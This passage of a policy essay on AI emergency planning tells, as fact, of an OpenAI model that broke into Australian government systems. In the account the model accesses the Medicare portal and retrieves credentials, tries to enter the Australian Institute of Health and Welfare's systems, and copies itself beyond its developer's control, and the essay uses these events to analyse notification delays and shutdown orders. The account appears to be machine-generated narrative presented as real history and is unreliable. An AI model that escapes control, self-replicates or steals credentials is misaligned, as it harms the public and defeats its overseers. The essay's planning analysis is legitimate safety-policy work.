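OpenAI found the breach only because it was searching billions of past training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It then waited about four weeks before emailing a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am and went unread for almost 36 hours, until the agency's daily check of the inbox. The agency seems not to have noticed the intrusion in the 83 days before that.

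In the race between copying and response, D stood for the time until someone notices. The Australian timeline shows that a government has to divide it into parts:

D = time for the developer to notice + time for it to tell the government + time for the message to reach someone who can act

The total here is 54 + 29 + 9 = 92 days. OpenAI accounts for 83 of them, but the other nine would have been enough to make a shutdown order too late. If the company had written on the morning of the breach, and the message had taken the same nine days to reach the centre of government, a model that needed four days to copy itself would have finished five days before the message arrived.

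The delays would probably be shorter in an emergency. By the time of the email, the model was no longer in the system, and OpenAI presented the matter as a security vulnerability. An urgent warning about a model that was still copying itself would presumably have gone faster. On the other hand, OpenAI was looking through records of its own training runs, which should be easier than spotting a copy on a stranger's computers.

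OpenAI has since improved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and promised to give immediate notice in future. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and told the New South Wales government about a later breach within 48 hours.

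Even 48 hours may be too slow. In the earlier example of an adaptive plan, taking that long would move the date when the shutdown order stops working from 2029 to 2027 at the latest. Hospitals and water companies would then have needed to start their two years of preparation for manual operation by 2025.

The first notice was also wrong on one point. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys), but it later stated publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. Kwon told the inquiry that it is better to inform people with partial information. That is surely right in an emergency, but officials will then be acting on reports that change. A plan should specify which steps they can take on an unconfirmed report, such as asking providers to preserve records, and which need confirmation.

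Kwon explained that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. A plan can easily prevent this ordinary mistake by naming a duty officer on each side and testing their phone numbers. The incident strengthens the case for Mengesha and colleagues' proposal to check contacts with AI companies before a crisis.

Australia has begun to consider stronger measures. The government set up a task force, and Information Age reports that the breach has given it more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI says it would support mandatory disclosure. A legal deadline could shorten the 29 days between discovery and reporting. It would not shorten the nine days inside government or the 54 days before discovery, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

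The shutdown order and any reporting scheme depend most on prompt notice, as does Sobel's clause if it is to work before there is visible damage. Tracking computing resources would reduce that dependence by giving the government another way to find an escaped model. Manual services depend least on prompt notice, since a hospital can disconnect its AI systems when they begin to fail, but a warning would let it disconnect them before they did any harm.

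### Why failures dominate the record

Before the model broke into Australia's Medicare portal, it tried and failed to enter the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's systems to get non-public data. The break-in led to a task force and a parliamentary hearing. The failed attempt became public only because OpenAI found it while reviewing the successful one.

The same thing happens with plans. Inquiries follow disasters and rarely examine a response that went well. When meningitis B broke out in Kent, health services quickly rolled out immunisation and antibiotics. The Cabinet Office mentions the episode only as one item in a list, and nobody will spend years establishing which of the plan's assumptions held.

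This makes it hard to learn from failures alone whether planning for several futures works. Finding that nine out of ten failed plans relied on a single scenario would count against single scenarios only if successful plans relied on them less often. If 90% of all plans rely on one, we would expect about nine out of ten failed plans to do so by chance. Britain comes close to this, because its risk assessment has set out one reasonable worst case for each risk. The plans that coped with storms and heatwaves came from the same system as the plan that failed against Covid-19.

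After 2020 it was obvious that planners should have asked about symptomless spread, but in 2011 it was one of many things they could have asked about. If a plan makes ten independent assumptions and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 65% chance that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An inquiry will then identify the wrong assumption, and in hindsight the planners will look careless even if every assumption was reasonable when they made it.

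Many of the plans are also secret. The UK's plans for catastrophic risks and the findings of its capabilities assessment are internal, so outsiders can't count how many plans officials have tested, or how many they fixed before anything went wrong. The public may never learn that a shutdown order deterred a developer from taking a risk, or that officials strengthened one after an exercise.

Governments could improve the record by writing down a plan's assumptions in advance and checking them after every incident, including those that ended well. For the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, that would mean finding out which control stopped the model and whether that control would stop a more capable one.
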